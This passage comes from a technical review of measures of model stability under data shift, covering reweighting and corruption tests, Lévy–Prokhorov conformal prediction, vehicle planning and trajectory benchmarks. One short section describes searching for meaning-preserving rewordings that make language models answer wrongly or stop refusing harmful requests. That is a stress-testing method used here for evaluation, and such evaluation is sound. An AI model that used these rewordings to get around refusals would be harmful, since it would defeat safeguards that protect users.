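In all three cases, the more accurate model was less sensitive. On the insurance data, accuracy probably explains part of the difference, since the logistic regression's error was only seven points below 40%, while the network's was 11 points below. With inputs fixed, the reweighting formula gives a stability of about 0.003 for the regression and 0.007 for the network. On the other two data sets, the accuracies were too close to explain much of the difference, but three comparisons are too few to show that simpler models are more stable.

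On the COVID-19 data, both models were sensitive to age. The logistic regression had high accuracy for patients under 40 and for those aged 70 or over, but its macro F1 score was much lower for both groups. An F1 score penalizes both false alarms and missed cases for one outcome. Macro F1 averages the scores for the two outcomes, so the rarer outcome counts as much as the common one. For example, if 90 of 100 young patients survive and a model predicts survival for everyone, its accuracy is 90%, but its macro F1 is only 0.47, the average of 0.95 for survival and 0 for death.

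Blanchet and colleagues concluded that the model relied too much on age, predicting survival for the young and death for the old whatever their other symptoms. When they trained a separate logistic regression for each age group, macro F1 rose substantially for the youngest and oldest patients. Age is a real risk factor for death from COVID-19, so a model isn't faulty just because it is sensitive to age. The stability measure suggested age as the feature to check, but the evidence of a fault came from the F1 scores, which a tester could have calculated for each age group without the measure.

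### Language models

Liu, Li and colleagues presented a version of the measure for language models in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, a 2024 workshop paper. They tested eight open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, from the Vicuna, Llama 2, Mistral, DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen families. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest.

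The general test used 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models. Small numerical changes to text usually produce nonsense, and many language models' interfaces don't provide gradients. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the gradient search with a choice among reworded questions. For each question, another language model wrote several rewordings, and GPT-4 judged whether they kept the original meaning. A rewording that changed the meaning had an infinite cost. GPT-4 also marked the answers right or wrong, which gave a 0/1 loss. The rest of the calculation was the same as before, with a search over h.

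The rankings changed with the weights and the threshold. Like the rival model in the previous section, a language model with few errors can have many correct answers that are easy to turn into errors.

Liu and colleagues also tested how stably the models refused harmful requests. Mistral's model was among the most stable of its size on the general questions but much less stable on the harmful requests. In another comparison, one model complied slightly less often than another but was less stable at thresholds of 10% to 20%. Unlike the rate of compliance, the stability measure accounts for how large the changes were.

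However, the printed formula for the cost of a rewording appears to contain a mistake. It is

θ₁ × w × cosine similarity × ratio of lengths,

where w is the weight of the question, cosine similarity compares the meanings of the two versions, and the last factor divides the length of the longer version by that of the shorter one. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical texts and falls as they become less alike, so it can't serve as a distance. With θ₁ at 2, as in one of the experiments, leaving a question unchanged would cost 2, and a rewording of the same length with a similarity of 0.9 would cost only 1.8. Larger changes in meaning would be cheaper, and even the original data would have a positive cost.

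Using 1 minus the similarity would fix this, giving costs of 0 and 0.2. Liu and colleagues describe their cost as a penalty on changes in meaning, so they may have used a proper distance in the experiments and misprinted it in the paper. Jiashuo Liu gave the same formula in an October 2024 talk and labelled the term "semantic similarity". If the experiments used the printed version, the rankings that involve rewording are unreliable. Even the corrected version would need care, because a rewording with a similarity of exactly 1 would have zero cost, however long it was.

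A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, so some wrong answers are due to chance. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 5% of the time whatever the wording. If a tester tries ten rewordings, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the search would count this as a successful corruption. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar, 2025) describes a test of whether altered inputs change a model's responses by more than random variation would. The method also controls the error rate when a tester tries several alterations. A tester could use it to check the rewordings returned by a search for the smallest harmful change, though it doesn't do that search itself.

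### Predicting natural shifts

A measure of stability would be most useful if models with higher values lost less accuracy when real data changed. None of these experiments tested this, because the evaluation data always came from the same source as the training data and the search created all the shifts. The income records would have allowed a direct test, since the survey covers every American state and Blanchet and colleagues used only California. They could have calculated the stability of several models on Californian data and compared the ranking with the models' accuracy in other states.

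Tests of this kind exist for measures that only reweight cases. Namkoong and colleagues compared their stability values with results from later years of a health survey, and Li, Namkoong and Xia compared worst-case risk with accuracy on later satellite images. A similar study of the combined measure would also need to vary its penalties, since a ranking that predicts accuracy at one setting may not predict it at another.

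No applications of the combined measure seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026, though work on related problems has continued. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, released a software library with 79 methods for training models to withstand shifts. Two of the measure's four inventors worked on the library, but the measure evaluates models that have already been trained. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train a neural network to change ordinary data into the cases where a model does worst. Once trained, the network can produce new test cases without a separate search for each one. They tested it on artificial data and on images.

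*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) draws many possible group shares from a chosen range and uses reweighting to calculate a model's fairness at each one, rather than looking for the smallest harmful change. A tester could use this method for error rates. In the running example, if group B's share were equally likely to be anything from 10% to 90%, the error rate would range from 7.5% to 27.5% and would reach the 20% threshold with a probability of 37.5%. That probability depends on the chosen range, just as the stability measure depends on its penalties, but a hospital or company may find it easier to estimate a plausible range of group shares than to set a penalty for reweighting.

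## Separate limits for small changes and replaced data, and averaged scores

A tester who can't decide how heavily to penalize corruption and reweighting can limit the two kinds of change separately. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows every case to move by up to a distance ε and a share ρ of the cases to be replaced by anything. The tester then works out the most harm that such a change can do. These limits cover many shifts that will never happen. A simpler approach is to choose a few specific shifts, test the model on each and average the results, but the average covers only the chosen shifts.

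### A limit on distance and a limit on share

The two limits come from the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, named after the mathematicians Paul Lévy and Yuri Prokhorov. In the version that Aolaritei and colleagues use,

LP_ε(P, Q) = the smallest share of probability that must move farther than ε to turn P into Q.

This is a transport cost that is zero for moves of up to ε and one for every longer move. A shift that raises group B from 20% to 60% of cases therefore has a size of 0.4 whenever the groups are more than ε apart, whereas under squared distance its size would grow with the distance between them.

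Aolaritei and colleagues prove that a distribution Q is within a distance ρ of P exactly when two steps can turn P into Q. The local step moves each case by at most ε. The global step then replaces at most a share ρ of the cases with arbitrary ones. If ρ is zero, only the local step remains, as in an adversarial test. If ε is zero, only the global step remains, and the distance becomes the total variation distance, which for a finite set of cases is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

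The replacements can have new labels as well as new inputs, so the limits cover a group with no reference cases, or a clinic that grades some scans by a different rule, as long as the affected share is at most ρ.

For a classifier whose labels stay fixed in the local step, the highest possible error rate is

worst-case error = (share of cases with distance to error ≤ ε) + ρ,

up to a maximum of 100%. An attacker can reach this figure by turning every case within ε of an error into one, then replacing a share ρ of the remaining correct cases with errors. No allowed change can do more. Each error in the new data either comes from a case that was within ε of an error, or from a case that moved farther than ε, and at most a share ρ did that.

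In the running example, let ρ be 5%. If ε is 0.5, no correct case is close enough to become an error in the local step, so the worst-case error is 10% + 5% = 15%. If ε is 0.71, the ten nearest correct cases can all become errors, so the worst-case error is 20% + 5% = 25%.

The bound is nearly exact for a new group that the model gets entirely wrong. For example, if the earlier group C made up 10% of cases, the error would be 19%, and the bound with ρ at 10% and no local movement would be 20%. For familiar groups, the bound can be far too high because it counts every replacement as an error. If group B grows to 60% of cases, covering the shift requires a ρ of 40%, which gives a worst-case error of at least 50%. The real error is 20%, because the model gets most of group B right.

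### Prediction sets that allow for a shift

Aolaritei and colleagues developed the approach for models that return a set of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction constructs such sets so that they contain the correct answer with a stated probability, such as 90%. Each possible answer gets a score, such as −ln p, that is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability p. The tester scores the correct answers for reference cases and finds a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new case, the set contains every answer with a score up to that threshold.

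After a shift, correct answers may have higher scores, so the sets miss them too often. If each score can rise by at most ε and a share ρ of the scores can become anything, the threshold has to be

(90% + ρ) quantile of the reference scores + ε,

plus a small correction for the finite sample. With 1,000 reference cases, the ordinary method uses the 901st lowest score. With ρ at 5%, the robust method uses the 952nd and adds ε. If ρ reaches 10%, no finite threshold is high enough, and only a set of all possible answers is safe.

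Here ε limits the change in the score, not in the input. To calculate ε, a tester multiplies the input limit by the fastest rate at which the score can change as the input changes. Aolaritei and colleagues found that this rate gave a very loose limit for image classifiers, so they used a multiplier of 2 instead because it worked in their tests. The formal guarantee may therefore not hold for those tests.

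Aolaritei and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs and changed between 1% and 5% of the test labels. Ordinary prediction sets fell increasingly short of 90% coverage (the share of sets that contain the labelled answer), while the robust sets reached it in every test. An earlier method that allows only reweighting also reached 90%, but they had to tune it separately for each combination of noise and wrong labels. Its sets were similar in size to the robust sets on ImageNet but much larger on the digits.

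They also tested a natural shift, using wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in new locations. The smallest sets with 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 possible classes. They found these sets by trying many pairs of ε and ρ on the shifted photographs themselves. This shows that suitable limits existed, but not that a tester could have chosen them in advance.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested the same method on ImageNet-C and on forecasts of where vehicles will be in six seconds. For the forecasts, the prediction set is a circle around the predicted position. They set the threshold on vehicles driving straight and tested it on turning vehicles, which were absent from the reference data.

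| Test | Ordinary sets: coverage and size | Robust sets: coverage and size |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, mildest level | 87.4%, 1.8 of 1,000 classes | 90.7%, 2.5 of 1,000 classes |
| Turning vehicles | 66.9%, radius 20.3 m | 90.5%, radius 30.2 m |

The coverage figures are averages over many random samples of 1,000 reference cases. The robust sets reached 90% coverage for only 74.5% of samples under blur and 65.7% for turning vehicles. A stricter version reached 90% coverage for every sample, but its sets grew to 6.8 classes and a radius of 36.7 m.

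The image limits also suited only mild corruption, because Long and colleagues chose them to give 90% coverage at the lowest severity. With these limits, the stricter version met its target for all three corruptions tested only at the two mildest of five severity levels. Wider limits would cover stronger corruption but make the sets larger. Long and colleagues describe it as an open problem to estimate the limits from data while allowing for errors in the estimate.

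### Planning around other vehicles

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses robust prediction sets to steer a simulated car around two other vehicles. The planner keeps the car out of a region around each vehicle's forecast position. The regions should contain the vehicles' true positions throughout the drive with 90% probability.

Because driving behaviour varies, a generative model simulates forecast errors to match how fast the other vehicles are currently moving sideways. The planner sets the regions from these errors, then widens them in case the generator is inaccurate. One version bases the amount of widening on data collected under the new conditions, and another bases it on a theoretical bound on the generator's error.

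Rahaman and colleagues tested ten shifted environments, including five that the generator hadn't been trained on. Both versions kept 90% coverage and nearly perfect safety in all ten. Without widening, the car sometimes collided when it followed its first plan to the end. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage fell, so a low collision rate doesn't prove that the regions were large enough. The paper gives the full Lévy–Prokhorov threshold, but its simulations use only the local limit, so they don't test the allowance for replaced data.

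### Fixing the size or fixing the damage

With the combined stability measure, a tester fixes the damage and finds the size of the smallest change that causes it, whereas with the Lévy–Prokhorov limits, the tester fixes the size of the change and finds the greatest damage it can cause. The tester can convert between the two by finding which limits keep the error below the threshold. In the running example, the error stays below 20% if ε is less than about 0.71 and ρ is less than 10 percentage points.

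The stability measure adds up the movements of all cases, so moving all 100 cases by 0.71 gives a total ten times as large as moving only the ten near ones. The local limit applies to each case separately and allows both changes, so it more naturally describes a fault that affects every input slightly, such as a dirty lens.

The global limit doesn't help compare classifiers by error rate, because it adds the same amount to each one's worst-case error until the total reaches 100%. The table compares the running example with the rival model introduced earlier, which makes eight errors but has twelve correct cases only 0.5 away from an error. ρ is 5% in every row.

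| ε | Worst-case error, running example | Worst-case error, rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 25% |
| 0.71 | 25% | 25% |

Setting ρ to zero would lower every figure by five points and leave the ranking unchanged. An adversarial test would give the same ranking, which doesn't depend on whether a model's errors are concentrated in group B. ρ matters more for prediction sets, because raising it brings in the highest reference scores, which can differ between models with the same error rate.

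### Averaging over chosen shifts

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) averaged results over three shifts for models that predict the paths of road users. They sorted about 45,000 existing recordings of traffic scenes by some property, trained models on most of them, and withheld scenes from one extreme for testing.

BackgroundAgents withholds the scenes with the most road users that don't affect the car's decisions, then removes those road users from the scenes, so it alters inputs as well as selecting them. EgoSafeShift withholds the scenes with the highest scores for safety relevance, such as those where other vehicles cross the car's path. Environments withholds scenes with distinctive road layouts, mostly long, straight roads.

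The score for each benchmark compares a model's errors with those of a reference model. For one measure of error, let S and U be the model's errors on scenes like those in training and on the withheld scenes, and let S₀ and U₀ be the reference model's. The score is

the average over five measures of √[(S₀/S) × (U₀/U)],

so higher is better. The overall score is the average over the three benchmarks. Navarro and colleagues compute it in two ways. For quality, the reference is a naive model that receives only the car's own past movement. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on a random split of the scenes.

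The table gives both averages and the collision rate on the withheld EgoSafeShift scenes. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's actual path.

| Model | Quality | Stability | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 6.6% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 3.2% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 7.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 7.8% |
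| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 | 5.3% |

Wayformer has the highest quality, but its collision rate is twice AutoBot's and higher than the naive model's. Three of the five averaged measures are based on the distance between predicted and actual positions, where Wayformer is much better than the naive model. On EgoSafeShift, its ratio is about 5.0 for the final position but 0.87 for collisions, and the low collision ratio can't be seen from the average. AutoBot has the lowest stability, but someone who cares most about collisions might still prefer it.

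The stability score can also hide a loss on withheld scenes. If a model's errors were half the reference's on familiar scenes and double the reference's on withheld ones, its stability would be √(2 × 0.5) = 1, the same as if nothing had changed. Wayformer scores 1.03 on EgoSafeShift, although its error in the final position is 11% higher on the withheld scenes than on the familiar ones.

The naive model ranks first for stability only because it scored 1.19 on Environments. Without that benchmark, it would rank fourth of five. Its error in the final position was about 8 m on both parts of Environments, compared with more than 10 m on both parts of the random split. Dividing the same scenes differently can't make both parts easier for the same model, so the two training runs probably produced models of different quality, unless the sets of scenes also differed. Navarro and colleagues attribute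 all the differences to the shifts, but they trained each model only once per benchmark, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The separate results are more informative than the average because each concerns a shift that someone has described. On the withheld EgoSafeShift scenes, the four more advanced models had collision rates 21% to 45% higher than on familiar scenes. On Environments, their collision rates stayed about the same or fell, while their errors in the final position rose by 8% to 37%. A developer who expects more dangerous traffic can therefore prepare for more collisions, while one who expects new road layouts can prepare for larger errors in the final position. A worst-case search over all small changes wouldn't give either developer this information.

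The running example shows that the methods can give very different results. Suppose the tester expects three possible shifts: group B grows to 60% of cases, group A grows to 90%, or random noise of size 1 or less affects the inputs. The error rates would be 20%, 7.5% and, with the noise distribution used earlier, 10.2%. Their average is 12.6%, well below the threshold, although the error rate for the first shift reaches it. Limits of ε = 1 and ρ = 40% cover all three shifts but give a worst-case error of 60%.

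If each of the three shifts is plausible, the highest error on the list, 20%, is a more useful warning than 12.6% or 60%. Its usefulness still depends on the list being complete. If group C made up a quarter of cases and the model got all of them wrong, the error would be 32.5%, which is below the 60% bound but well above anything on the list.
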